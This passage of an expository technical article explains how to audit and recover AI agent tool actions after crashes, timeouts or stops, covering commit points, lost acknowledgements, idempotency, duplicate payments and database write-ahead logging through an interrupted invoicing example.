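# Rollback and audit of AI agent actions after an interruption

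## Background: how an agent acts and how it can be interrupted

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and that can act through tools as well as write text. It can add a row to a database, charge a card, edit a file or send an email, and these changes remain after the run ends. If a crash, a timeout or a person pressing Stop interrupts the run partway, somebody has to audit it, which means finding out which changes took effect, before repeating the task, reversing part of it or signing it off. In the strict sense used by database engineers, rollback means cancelling work before it becomes lasting. It is only one way to undo an agent's actions, and it is often no longer available after an interruption.

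Any program that sends a request over a network can lose the reply, and engineers of databases and payment services settled on remedies long before language models could call tools. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) points out that agents face the same problem but do not get these remedies by default. An agent that can complete a task may still fail to recover from a fault in it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran agents through the same workflows twice, once undisturbed and once with a fault in which the remote service made the change but its confirmation never arrived. Two small, freely downloadable models completed 83.5 per cent of the undisturbed runs. Of the cases they had completed undisturbed, they handled only 46.7 per cent correctly when the confirmation was lost, averaged over three recovery methods. Commercial models showed a similar gap.

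### The loop and the harness

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the program around the model that turns its replies into actions. According to Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, the harness assembles each request to the model, runs the tool calls, determines which of them need a person's permission, records the conversation, handles failures and reports the outcome to the user.

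The harness first sends the model the user's instruction and a description of each available tool. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request giving the name of a tool and the arguments for it. If the reply is a tool call, the harness reads the arguments, runs the operation, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call. Anthropic's guide for developers, *How tool use works*, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, gives a minimal example in which the model requests the command that lists the files in a folder, the harness executes it, and the list becomes part of the next prompt.

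Three features of this loop matter when something goes wrong. The first is that the model's only information about the outside world is the text the harness appends. If the harness appends "timeout", the model has only that word to work from, regardless of what the remote service did.

A single reply can also contain several tool calls. Harnesses often run these in parallel, and they can finish in a different order than the model requested them.

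A turn of the Codex loop always ends with a closing message from the model. In Bolin's example, the message says that the agent has added the file the user asked for. The file is on the disk before the model writes this message, so an interruption between the two leaves a finished change unreported. A model can also report a change that never took place.

### Where the change happens

Some tools act on the machine where the harness runs. File edits and shell commands usually do. The harness starts a shell command as a separate process, which can keep running after the harness exits, so the harness may have limited control even over local actions.

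With other tools, the harness only sends a message, and another computer does the work. To insert a database row, the harness sends a statement over a connection to a database server, which writes the row. To charge a card, it sends a request to a payment company, whose computers make the charge and whose records show whether it succeeded. The AI provider can also run tools itself. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches and some code on its own servers, and the operation usually finishes before the developer's program receives any information about it. Servers that receive a request often send requests to other servers, so one tool call may start work on computers to which the harness has no connection.

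Sah and colleagues therefore distinguish the return, which is the text that comes back to the agent, from the side effect, which is the change to the database, account balance or file store. A conversation log tends to merge the two. The distinction is unnecessary in an undisturbed run, because the return and the side effect agree.

Business tasks often involve several such systems. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that creates an invoice, updates a business record and notifies a customer, using a different service for each step. Even if the harness keeps its own records correctly, it may still be unable to make those services succeed or fail together.

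### Persistent change, commit and acknowledgement

A persistent change is a change outside the model's context that remains after the agent's process has ended. Examples include a new database row, a card charge, a new line in a saved file and an email in somebody's inbox. The model's plan to send an invoice is not a persistent change, since it exists only in the conversation. According to *Reliability*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, data from finished transactions should also survive a power cut or an operating system failure. Even if the computer is beyond repair, an engineer can move its surviving disks to a similar machine and find those transactions intact.

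The commit is the point at which a system makes a change lasting, so that ending the request no longer prevents it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of stop controls in agent software, places the commit where the tool can no longer revoke the action by itself. For an email, this is the handover for delivery, and for a payment, it is the request that captures the money. A change passes through several stages before the commit, and the effect of an interruption depends largely on which stage it hits.

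Databases let a program choose when to commit its changes. A transaction is a group of updates that take effect together or not at all. The tutorial in the PostgreSQL manual gives the example of a transfer of 100 dollars from Alice to Bob, in which the bank must never debit her without crediting him. To group updates this way, a program explicitly opens a transaction and ends it with a commit command. Otherwise, according to PostgreSQL's *BEGIN*, each statement is its own transaction and commits as soon as it has executed successfully.

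An acknowledgement is a reply that tells the caller a request was carried out. PostgreSQL guarantees that once it has completed and acknowledged a transaction, even an immediate crash will not lose it. However, a caller that receives no acknowledgement cannot assume that nothing changed. Zhu and colleagues distinguish a response that certifies a settled result from one that confirms only that the service received the request. An agent can easily mistake the second for the first.

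### Kinds of interruption

An interruption is any event that cuts off a run before its normal end. Five kinds matter here, and they differ mainly in what they leave running.

When the harness crashes, the loop ends and no new tool call can start, but work already handed to other programs can continue. A database session may stay active on the server after the client program has died, according to AWS's *Dead connection handling in PostgreSQL*. Commands on the harness's own machine sometimes survive the crash too. Joshi killed one harness mid-command three times, and the command died each time, but in other harnesses Joshi saw a tool's process survive and finish later.

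When the network drops, the programs at both ends keep running but can no longer communicate. The far end may take some time to detect this. AWS puts the delay at about a minute with the default settings of its Aurora version of PostgreSQL, and a server busy with a long query may not detect the loss until the query finishes. Some systems treat a lost connection as a request to cancel. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of a common standard for connecting models to tools, requires servers that communicate over HTTP to treat a client's disconnection this way, although the processing may already be over by then.

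When a deadline passes, the caller stops waiting, but the work it requested may continue. *Status Codes*, a reference page for the widely used remote-call system gRPC, warns that an operation may have completed successfully even if the caller receives a deadline error, for instance because the reply was slow. An expired deadline does send the server a cancellation, but according to gRPC's *Cancellation*, the library generally can't interrupt the server's own code, which has to check for the signal itself. A server that does check may stop between two steps of a longer operation, so *User request cancellation and deadlines*, a user guide for the code-review system Gerrit, advises clients to assume neither success nor failure.

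When the remote service fails, the model and the harness keep running and go on to the next step, quite possibly by sending the same request again. The service may have failed before doing anything or after doing everything except reply. Li built test cases for both situations, and the agent receives the same server error in each. A batch may also stop partway, with some records changed and others untouched.

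The effect of a person's intervention depends on which control they use and how the harness implements it. A pause holds the run for a decision and saves its state so it can resume, while a stop is meant to end the run. Either can leave a tool call running. Khan found pauses that held back one action while another from the same step went ahead, and Joshi found a shell command that ran to its end after a stop.

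These events also occur together. A dropped connection often appears as a passed deadline, because the harness can observe only that no reply has come. A person who sees an agent stuck waiting for a dead service may well press Stop, which adds a second interruption.

### An interrupted invoice

A small billing task brings these pieces together. An agent has instructions to do four things:

1. insert invoice 204 in a PostgreSQL database;
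2. charge the customer's card 1,200 euros through a payment service;
3. add a line to a ledger file;
4. email the customer.

The connection drops during step 2, and the harness then crashes. An operator later finds the process stopped, with whatever log it had written, and does not yet know whether the customer has paid.

The database, the payment service, the disk and the mail server each commit separately. PostgreSQL committed the insert in the first step as soon as the statement succeeded, unless the harness had opened a transaction first, in which case the insert still needed a commit command. The steps also may not have run in the order of the instructions, because the model could have requested several of them in one reply.

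The operator has three questions. The first is which of the four changes now exist in the systems that hold them, regardless of the agent's last message. The second is what may still happen. Li's tests include requests that the caller has given up on but that take effect later, with delays of up to two hours, so a payment record with no charge at noon might have one by 12:30.

The third is which steps the operator can safely repeat or undo. Sah and colleagues describe almost this case, a subscription renewal for 1,200 in which the payment goes through, the reply gets lost and an automatic retry charges the customer again. But if the operator does nothing, the company may never collect the money or send the email. Whether a retry is safe depends largely on whether the charge carried an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request. The company can refund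 a customer who has paid twice, but Li still counts the second charge as a duplicate because it took place.

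## When a change counts as begun

The operator in the billing example will want to know whether the card charge had begun when the connection dropped. The answer depends on what "begun" means, since it can refer to several points in the processing of a request, and these can be minutes or hours apart. The harness may have sent the charge without the payment service receiving it. The charge may be waiting in the service's queue, or it may have gone through without anyone on the agent's side knowing.

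### The stages of one action

An action that runs to its end passes through up to eight stages. For the charge of 1,200 euros they are:

1. Intended: the model has produced the tool call, but the harness has not yet sent anything to the payment service.
2. Sent: the harness has put the request on the network.
3. Accepted: the payment service has received the request and taken it on, perhaps by placing it in a queue.
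4. Partly applied: the service has made some of the necessary changes. It may have reserved the money on the card without collecting it.
5. Committed: the service has captured the money.
6. Visible to others: anyone with access who looks up the customer's payments will find the charge.
7. Acknowledged: the harness has received a reply confirming the charge.
8. Recorded by the agent: the harness has saved that reply where it will survive a crash.

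The order can vary, and some actions skip stages. In the simulated mail service that Li built for testing agents, a search of sent messages lags by two minutes, so the acknowledgement arrives before the message becomes visible. One of the social platforms in the same test has no way to list posts, so an agent that posts there can never look up the result.

A reply can also arrive before the work is done. The HTTP standard, RFC 9110, defines a status code for this case, 202 Accepted. According to *2××*, a reference page on HTTP's success codes, such a request "might or might not eventually be acted upon", because the server may still disallow it during processing. HTTP has no way to send a second status code once the work is finished, so the page recommends that the reply point to a status monitor, where the client can look up the result later. A harness that marks every reply in the 200 range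 as "done" will record a queued payment as completed.

The harness can most easily observe the step from intending an action to sending it, because the harness does the sending. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a runtime that stands between agents and the outside world, uses this step to sort crashes into three cases. If the runtime finds no stored intent for an operation, it never called the outside service. If it finds an intent and can certify that it had not yet sent the request, it abandons the attempt. If it may have begun sending the request, the outcome stays unknown until evidence from the service settles it.

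Restoring an agent to an earlier save point changes its record but does not reverse a charge, because the charge is not part of the agent's internal state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their state over long periods, excludes both payments and sent messages from that state.

### Where a fault can strike

Sah and colleagues divide the same sequence by the point at which something goes wrong. They call a change to the remote system a mutation, and their benchmark, UndoBench, defines five fault boundaries around it:

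- before the mutation, when the request fails before the remote service starts work, for instance because no connection can be made;
- during the mutation, when the service fails partway through its changes;
- after the mutation but before the acknowledgement, when the change has committed and the confirmation gets lost;
- after the acknowledgement but before the checkpoint, when the harness receives the confirmation and crashes before saving it;
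- during compensation, when the fault hits an action meant to offset an earlier one.

How well agents recover from an interruption depends heavily on when a change counts as begun. Refunds are easy to overlook here. A refund is also a request, so it can get lost in the same ways as the charge it reverses.

The scheme has no obvious place for a request that the service has accepted but not started on, because the transport did not fail before reaching the service and no mutation is under way. Li covers this case by classifying the request by its outcome instead of by when the fault occurs. The hidden outcome is one of five: absent, committed, late, partial or duplicated. A request that waits in a queue and goes through after the caller's timeout is "late". "Duplicated" includes cases where the network delivers one request twice, so an agent can cause two charges by sending one request.

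Sah and colleagues separate three levels at which an agent's actions can be counted. A physical invocation is one request sent across the network. A committed mutation is a lasting change on the remote service, such as a new ledger entry. A semantic effect is the business result the task called for, such as a reconciled balance or a notified engineer. If a harness sends a charge for an invoice twice and the service recognises the repeat, the result is two invocations and one mutation. If the customer had already paid the invoice by bank transfer, even a single successful charge would be one mutation too many, because the task was to get the invoice paid once.

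For each tool call, UndoBench's log uses separate fields to record whether the change committed externally and whether the agent received the acknowledgement. A single "success" field could not represent a case where a charge committed but the reply was lost.

### Four answers to "had it begun?"

An action can defensibly be counted as begun as early as the moment the harness sends the request. This is the right test for deciding whether to repeat the action, because once the first request has been sent, a second may produce a second change. Before repeating it, the harness needs either evidence about the first request or a service that can recognise a repetition. The test also matters for judging the agent's conduct. An agent that sent a charge at 12:00 did not disobey a stop issued at 12:01, even if the money moved at 12:30. The test's weakness is that it also counts an action as begun when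 the request was lost in transit, and the company must send that request again to be paid.

When the goal is to stop a change, it is more useful to count the change as begun once the service accepts the request. Until then, cutting the connection may keep the request from arriving. Zhu and colleagues point out that after acceptance, a local program cannot guarantee cancellation unless the service offers a way to cancel.

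Whether a charge was authorised can also depend on when the service accepted it. Zhu and colleagues distinguish services that check the caller's authority when they accept a request from services that check it when the effect commits. Suppose the payment service accepts the charge at 12:00, the operator withdraws the agent's permission at 12:05 and the service captures the money at 12:30. The charge was authorised under the first rule but not under the second, which only the payment service could have enforced, by checking again at 12:30. An audit that records only one time for the charge will give the wrong answer under one of the two rules.

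A third answer is that a change begins with its first lasting write, the first trace that remains after the request ends. This tells an operator whether there is anything to clean up. Sah and colleagues interrupted several operations partway and found leftovers that were neither the old state nor the finished new one. One was a lockfile, which the version-control program Git creates to keep two programs from changing the same data at once. Nothing removed it after the interruption, and Git failed on the next attempt. Another was an unfinished multipart file upload. The storage service's ordinary check for a file did not reveal it, and the agent sent the file again. Both interrupted attempts interfered with the next one, even though neither had completed the intended change.

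The commit is the latest of the four. Khan places it where the tool can no longer revoke the action by itself, and uses it as the definition of execution. Under this definition, submitting a request for approval is not execution, and neither is any computation before the commit point. A charge has executed even though the payment company may agree to refund it, because the tool needs the company's cooperation to reverse it.

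Khan needed such a definition to test whether stop controls prevent rejected actions, as their design implies. Each test tool writes a single log entry at its commit point, so every test shows clearly whether the action was committed. The commit point also determines how an action can be undone. *Cordon* (2026), a design for running agents' work as transactions, holds back external effects until it has validated the whole transaction. It can discard effects it has not yet released, but handles those that have reached another system through audit or compensation.

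### Seven hard cases

These definitions agree on a card charge that completes in half a second, but they differ when an action stops partway or has no single midpoint. In each case below, the request had left the harness and the receiving system had accepted it.

| State at the interruption | Lasting trace? | Committed? |
|---|---|---|
| Open SQL transaction, client dead | None that readers will see | No |
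| Sequence number drawn, transaction rolled back | Usually, the used-up number | No |
| Half-written file | Yes | No clear commit point |
| Payment accepted and queued | The queue entry | No |
| Email in a send-delay window | The held message | No |
| Batch with half its rows written | Yes | Half the rows |
| Committed row that triggers a webhook | Yes | The row; the webhook separately |

Suppose the harness opened a transaction, inserted invoice 204 and crashed before sending the commit command. The database may already have written the row to disk, but other users cannot see it, and the server rolls the transaction back once it detects that the client has gone. It is fair to describe the invoice as "not begun", although the abandoned session can hold locks that keep other programs waiting until the rollback. The operator can be sure of that description only if they know that the harness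 never sent the commit command. If the harness sent it just before crashing, the invoice may exist, and the operator cannot tell the difference from the dead process alone.

A rollback can remove an invoice without freeing its number. Databases often draw invoice numbers from a sequence, a counter that many transactions share, and in PostgreSQL a rollback does not undo a change to a sequence. If the transaction drew number 204 and then rolled back, the next invoice gets 205, and an accountant will later find a gap. Under the commit test, the transaction changed nothing, even though the counter stays advanced.

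After a transaction draws 204, the sequence could issue it again if the database server crashes before the transaction commits, because the sequence may come back in either its old or its new state. Lane explained in *pgsql*, a mailing list that announces changes to PostgreSQL, that the manual needed rewording because its statement that sequence changes are never rolled back had led some readers to think a number is safely used up as soon as it is drawn. The manual advises committing first if the number will have a lasting use outside the database. An agent that puts "invoice 204" in an email before the commit risks giving two customers the same number.

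An ordinary file has no commit command. The harness passes bytes to the operating system, which keeps them in memory for a while before writing them to disk. If only the harness crashes, the bytes it had already passed on usually survive, though the ledger may end in half a line. If the power fails instead, some of those bytes could be lost too. Whether a write lasts therefore depends on the type of interruption. A program can approximate a commit point by writing a complete new copy of the file and then renaming it over the old one. Anyone who opens the ledger afterward finds either the old version or the new one, and perhaps a leftover temporary copy beside it.

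The commit test correctly classifies the queued payment as not executed, since the service has not captured the money. But an operator who therefore resends the charge may charge the customer twice, because the first request is still queued. If the service allows cancellation, the operator may have only a few minutes to cancel the first request.

Whether the email goes out after a crash can depend on where the undo timer runs, a detail that none of the definitions mention. Some mail systems hold a message for several seconds after Send so that the user can take it back. During that window the tool can still revoke the message on its own, and on Khan's definition it has not executed. If the timer runs on the mail provider's server and the harness crashes, the program that might have cancelled the message is no longer running, and the message goes out. If the timer runs in the crashed program,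 the message may never leave. Even after the window closes, the customer does not necessarily have the email, because a receiving mail server that accepts a message takes over responsibility for it and may deliver it later or return it.

Marking an interrupted batch as "begun" is accurate but of little use to the operator, who needs to know the status of each row. One fault in Li's tests interrupts a multi-row insert after the first half, on a service that does not treat the batch as all-or-nothing. If the batch contains twenty invoices, ten now exist. Sending it again duplicates those ten, and treating it as finished leaves the other ten uncreated. If the batch had run inside one database transaction, a single status would have covered all twenty.

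Khan acknowledges a similar limit in the commit-point definition. A card payment may consist of an authorisation, which reserves the money, and a later capture, which collects it. A multipart upload ends with a separate completion call, and some services create a resource first and activate it afterwards. Each step is visible from outside and has its own commit point. Khan treats each step as an action with its own approval, which works for deciding whether the step may proceed but does not tie the steps together. If a person approves the authorisation and then rejects the capture, the customer's money stays reserved until somebody releases it.

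The committed row raises the opposite problem because the agent's own action is complete but has set off another. The new row for invoice 204 might trigger a webhook, an HTTP request that one system sends to another automatically when an event occurs, and the warehouse might then begin packing the goods. Deleting the row does not recall the request, and the harness may have no record that the webhook exists. According to *Always-On Agents*, such effects often have no literal undo because the agent does not own the thing that changed. If code inside the database sends the webhook before the transaction commits, a rollback can also leave the warehouse packing an order for an invoice that was never saved.

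### Whether one answer can serve

No single test handles all seven cases. All seven changes count as "sent", so that test cannot separate a payment that somebody might still cancel from a row that is already permanent. Under the "committed" test, the answer is "no" for the open transaction, the queued payment and the email held on a server. If nobody acts for ten minutes, the transaction will probably disappear, the payment may become a charge and the email will be in the customer's inbox. An operator who has only the "no" cannot tell which of them needs attention now.

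Sending, acceptance and commit therefore have to be established separately for each system involved and for each step of a multi-step action. Recording the result requires two further distinctions. *Agent libOS* classifies a finished attempt as committed, failed or unknown. *Cordon* requires recovery to distinguish committed, aborted, pending and compensated effects. "Unknown" and "pending" are easy to confuse, but "unknown" means that the evidence doesn't show what happened, while "pending" is a state of the effect itself. A payment that the service reports as queued is pending, and its state is known. If a payment request timed out, the payment's state is unknown, and it may or may not be pending.

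The strongest objection to dividing an action into stages is practical. Someone looking at forty stopped runs in the middle of the night needs one simple answer and will not work through a set of stages for each tool call. More categories also give more chances to misread them. Most actions pass from sent to acknowledged so quickly that the stages in between hardly matter. A simpler rule also looks safe, which is to treat an action as begun, and not repeat it, if the request may have left the harness.

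That rule is a good default, but it only prevents a second charge. The first charge may never happen, and the rule doesn't help somebody decide whether to cancel. Khan's single yes or no is reliable because the test tools record the commit point directly. An operator dealing with an outside payment company usually has no such record and has to infer the commit from other evidence.

The objection is right, though, that the operator should only have to read a simple answer. In many cases, one word is enough. If the harness can prove that it never sent the request, nothing happened, and if the service has returned a final confirmation, the change took place. In other cases, the answer should be about what to do next, and the separate facts should determine it. For example, the operator might read, "Do not resend; the payment is queued and can still be cancelled." A field that records only whether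 the charge had begun doesn't contain enough information to produce that message.

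## Why an interruption can leave the outcome unknown

In the billing example, the connection dropped after the harness had sent a request to charge the customer 1,200 euros but before it received a reply. The network may have lost either the request or the reply, and the harness cannot determine which.

Adding more messages, such as having each side confirm what it receives, does not solve the problem. Computer scientists usually explain why with a story about two generals.

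### The two generals problem

Jim Gray, a database researcher, described the problem in 1978. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, a mathematical study of what computers in a network can know about one another, illustrates it with two divisions of an army camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or captured. Even on a night when every crossing succeeds, the generals cannot agree to attack.

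General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", but will not attack without knowing that it arrived. General B therefore sends back a confirmation. B does not know whether the confirmation arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it. A could confirm the confirmation, but then A would not know whether that message arrived.

The proof is by induction on the number of messages that have arrived by the time of the attack. If none have arrived, B does not know the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Suppose some number of messages is too few but one more would be enough. Whoever sends the extra message has to attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general may attack alone, the other must then attack even if it does not arrive. The smaller number would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

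The agent's problem is easier than the generals' because each general must be certain that the other will act at the same time, whereas the agent only needs to find out whether the charge went through, and receiving one reply can settle that. But the sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, and the harness is in that position after a dropped connection. Requiring the harness to confirm every reply would show the payment service whether its reply had arrived, but it would not help a harness that had received no reply.

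### What a remote call guarantees

Programmers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to make work on another computer look like an ordinary step in a program. *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes a system for doing this, built by the two at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. A program calls a procedure, the system sends the arguments to a second machine, the procedure runs there, and the result comes back. An agent's tool call to a remote service has the same form. A crash on a single machine normally stops the caller and the procedure together, but when they run on two machines, either can fail while the other carries on.

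Birrell and Nelson's remote procedure call system guarantees that if a call returns, the procedure has run exactly once. If the system reports an error instead, the procedure has run once or not at all, and "the user is not told which". The caller also cannot tell whether the server crashed or the network failed.

The system gives every call an identifier so that the call does not run twice. The identifier consists of the calling machine, the calling process and a sequence number. If no acknowledgement arrives, the system resends the same packet. The server keeps the number of the last call from each process and discards any packet whose number is not higher than that. During a long call, the caller's machine sends occasional probes and keeps waiting as long as the server's machine answers them, however slow the work is. An agent's tool call, by contrast, often has a fixed deadline.

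This protection against duplicates covers only copies of the same call. If the program reacts to an error by calling the procedure again, as an agent does when it sends a second charge after a timeout, the new call gets a new number and the server runs it.

### Why the network cannot settle it

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives a general reason why a more reliable network could not solve the problem. Some functions can be implemented completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. The network can provide a partial version, which may improve performance, but the applications still have to implement the full function.

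"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that checked data on every hop between gateway computers, but not while a gateway copied it internally. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes during this copying, about once in every million bytes. Programmers who had assumed the network was reliable ended up comparing damaged source files with old printouts by hand.

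The argument applies to acknowledgements too. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement to the sender whenever it delivered a message to the destination computer. This was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether that computer had acted on the message, and the computer could have crashed before doing so. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that the useful acknowledgement is "I did it" or "I didn't", and that only the target application can send it.

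The receiving computer could instead guarantee that the application will act on every request the computer accepts. Saltzer and colleagues agree that this works for some applications. It does not work where the application may refuse. For example, a payment service may accept a request and then decline the card.

The network cannot remove the agent's duplicates either. If an agent sends a second charge because it believes the first failed, the network treats the two requests as different messages and does not drop either one. Saltzer and colleagues point out that an apparent crash may only be a lost or long-delayed acknowledgement, in which case the retried request is a duplicate that only the application can detect.

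### Outcomes that look the same

Li gives a precise definition of outcomes that a caller cannot distinguish. Let *r* be a write request, *s* and *s′* two possible hidden outcomes, and *o* the response that the agent receives, which may be a timeout. The two outcomes are observation-equivalent for *o* if

P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s′*)

and if every read made before the effect of *r* becomes visible returns the same result under both. In other words, the response is equally likely under either outcome, and looking does not yet help.

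The charge of 1,200 euros could have any of the five hidden outcomes that Li distinguishes:

| Hidden outcome | State of the charge | What an early check of completed charges shows |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Not made, and never will be | No charge |
| Committed | Made once | One charge, or none if the list is out of date |
| Late | Not made yet, but the request is still on its way | No charge |
| Partial | Money reserved but not collected | No charge |
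| Duplicated | Made twice from a single request | Two charges, or fewer if the list is out of date |

After a payment request times out, an AI agent can't tell whether the charge has gone through, will go through later, or will never go through. If the payment service's list of charges is up to date, the agent can check it once to see whether the charge has gone through. If the charge isn't listed, the agent can't tell whether it is late or will never happen unless it later appears.

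The agent could also mistake a partial charge for an absent one if it can list only completed charges. A duplicated outcome is hard to notice too. When the network delivers a request twice in Li's tests, the agent receives an ordinary success message, so nothing prompts it to check.

The generals' difficulty has the same source. According to *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, the right action depends on both what has happened and what else the generals consider possible. Zhu and colleagues apply this idea in a planner for agents recovering from a fault. The planner starts with a supplied list of possible states and removes those that a new observation contradicts. It then forbids any action that would break a safety rule, such as the rule against duplicates, in even one of the remaining states. It uses probabilities only to choose among the permitted actions, so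 it rejects a forbidden action even when harm is unlikely.

That standard is strict, and a company that can easily refund a charge might prefer to resend it and accept an occasional duplicate. This may be sensible for small sums, but the company would only be deciding how much loss to accept. It still would not know the outcome of the first request.

### Why checking before repeating is not enough

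After a timeout, a careful agent reads the list of charges and resends the charge only if it is missing. Li proves that this cannot be reliable if the original request may still arrive. The proof covers every rule for choosing the next action from what the agent has observed so far. It applies to writes without an idempotency key, which the service carries out again each time it receives them.

Suppose the original request times out at time *t*₀. It may never take effect (the absent world), or it may take effect δ seconds after *t*₀ (the late world). Suppose also that in the absent world the policy is certain to complete the task within *T* seconds of the timeout.

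1. In the absent world, the customer is not charged unless the agent sends the request again. The policy must therefore repeat it no later than *t*₀ + *T*.
2. In the late world, no read can show the original charge before *t*₀ + δ, because it does not exist yet. If reads lag by λ seconds, the charge may stay hidden until *t*₀ + δ + λ.
3. If δ is greater than *T*, the agent has therefore seen the same things in both worlds when the time comes to repeat: a timeout and a list without the charge.
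4. The policy depends only on what the agent has seen, so the agent repeats the request in the late world too.
5. The repeated request produces one charge, and the original produces another at *t*₀ + δ.

Li states the result for δ > *T* + λ, a stricter condition than the argument needs. A read lag can only hurt the agent, since it can hide a charge that has already gone through. Randomness does not help the agent either. A language model may respond differently to the same history, but if it is certain to repeat the charge within *T* seconds in the absent world, it is also certain to do so in the late world.

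Suppose a request to charge a customer 1,200 euros times out at 12:00:00 but has only been delayed. At 12:00:50 the agent reads an up-to-date list of charges and doesn't find the charge. At 12:01:00 it sends the request again, and the payment goes through at once. It might check again at 12:01:10 and find exactly one charge of 1,200 euros, as the task required. At 12:01:30 the original request also goes through, and the customer has now paid 2,400 euros, although every check gave a correct result.

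An agent that waited ten minutes before checking would have avoided this duplicate, but not if the request had taken eleven minutes to arrive. No fixed waiting time rules out duplicates, because a request could be delayed for longer.

### Waiting when the delay has a known limit

The proof allows the original request to arrive as late as it likes. If the service guarantees a limit, the agent can wait until that limit has passed. Let *D* be the longest time between sending a request and its commit, and *L* the longest time before a committed change shows up in a read. The agent should wait until

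*D* + *L*

after sending the request, and then read. With a 90-second bound on the delay and a 120-second read lag, that is 210 seconds.

If the harness sent the charge at 12:00:00, the service will commit it by 12:01:30 or not at all. A charge committed at 12:01:30 may not appear in the list until 12:03:30. If the list shows the charge at 12:03:30, the agent doesn't need to send it again. If it doesn't, the original request can no longer take effect, and the agent can safely send a new one.

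The check is unreliable if the agent leaves out either part of the sum. An agent that waits only for the 120-second lag reads the list at 12:02:00, when the list may show nothing later than 12:00:00. Agents in Li's tests made this mistake, allowing for the documented lag but not for the time the request might still be in flight.

The wait also depends on when the bound starts. If the 90 seconds start when the request is sent and the harness times out after 30 seconds, it has 180 of the 210 seconds left to wait. In Li's proof, the count starts at the timeout instead, which would put the read 240 seconds after sending. A service may also guarantee only that it will commit within 90 seconds of accepting a request. The agent then needs a separate limit on how long the request can take to reach the service.

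A repeated request has its own delay and may time out too. Zhu and colleagues warn against applying the time bound for an initial request to later attempts, because an agent could conclude that a new request had finished while it was still in progress. Even if the same bound applies to each attempt, two timeouts in a row mean waiting 210 seconds twice.

### When the delay has no usable limit

Few services document how long a request can remain in flight, according to Li. An engineer could estimate a limit from past requests, but most of those will have run under normal conditions. Timeouts are more likely when a service is overloaded or restarting, which is also when a request may wait unusually long in a queue. Even if the slowest of ten thousand ordinary charges took 40 seconds, a charge made during an outage could take much longer.

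Delays can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that very long ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In one of Li's test settings, delays range from 40 seconds to two hours, and a delay is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range, such as five to ten minutes or thirty minutes to an hour. Extending a wait from five minutes to ten therefore covers about 13 per cent more of the requests. Extending it from thirty minutes to an hour adds the same share but takes thirty more minutes instead of five.

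An agent that knew the maximum delay was two hours could still wait that long and then check whether its request had taken effect. But the agents in the tests did not know this, and a real service may have no maximum delay. In that case, however long the agent waits, some requests can still take effect after it has repeated them.

Zhu and colleagues note that waiting on one uncertain step can use up the time needed for another. For example, the customer's invoice may be due today, and the email announcing it may depend on whether the payment went through.

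### What the service's records can settle

Li's result applies to a policy that always finishes the task, sends the charge without an idempotency key, and has no evidence of whether the first attempt went through. It does not show that the outcome of every timed-out charge stays unknown, or that every agent must sometimes charge twice. An agent that may leave the task unfinished can hand the charge to a person instead of repeating it. If the original request carried an idempotency key that the service still honours, the agent can repeat the request with the same key without creating a second charge.

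Otherwise, the agent needs better evidence, such as a new observation that would differ between the two worlds. For example, if the payment company confirms that it permanently discarded every request it received between 11:59 and 12:01, and its logs show that the charge request was among them, the operator can rule out a late charge. A more capable model does not help on its own, because the proof covers every way of reasoning from the same observations.

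The service's records are the most likely source of evidence about what happened to an interrupted request. Zhu and colleagues distinguish a query about the current state from one about the history of an attempt. A list of charges describes the current state, and it can be accurate while an earlier request is still waiting. A record of the attempt might show that the service has queued the request, which means the request did arrive, or that the service has permanently declined it, which rules out a late charge.

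Even the payment service's records may not settle the outcome immediately. If the request is still delayed in transit, the service will have no record of it and will correctly answer "not found", but the charge could still go through five minutes later. To prevent that, the service must be set to refuse the request if it arrives. Birrell and Nelson's numbering has this effect because once the server has accepted a newer call from a process, it discards any older packet from that process that arrives afterwards. The older call may already have run, but if it hasn't, it can no longer start.

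## What the agent's own log can prove

The payment company may take hours to answer a question about a missing charge, but the operator can usually open the harness's own log immediately. What the operator can prove from it depends on when the harness wrote each entry. If the harness writes an entry only after an action finishes, a crash partway through leaves no trace of the action in the log. A more carefully designed harness first writes an intent record, which describes the action it is about to take, and adds the result later. This order comes from databases, which can use such a log to repair their data after a crash. A harness cannot repair a charge that way, because the charge is on the payment company's computers.

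### How a database recovers from its log

A database changes copies of its data in memory and writes them back to disk later. A crash wipes the memory, and the disk may then lack changes from committed transactions and contain changes from unfinished ones. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a method from IBM for repairing both faults.

The method depends on two rules about order. First, the database may write a changed page to disk only after the log record needed to undo the change is there. This rule, called write-ahead logging, lets the database remove any unfinished change it finds on the disk. Second, the database may treat a transaction as complete only after all its log records, including the commit record, are on disk. This lets it rebuild any committed change missing from the disk.

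Each log record has a number, and each page carries the number of the record for its latest change. Suppose transaction T1 inserts invoice 204 on page A, while transaction T2 adds 300 euros to a customer's credit balance on page B. The log on disk reads:

| Record | Transaction | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 | Insert invoice 204 on page A |
| 2 | T2 | Add 300 euros to the balance on page B |
| 3 | T1 | Commit |

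The server then crashes. It had already written page B to disk with the extra 300 euros, but the new version of page A existed only in memory. On restart, the database makes three passes over the log:

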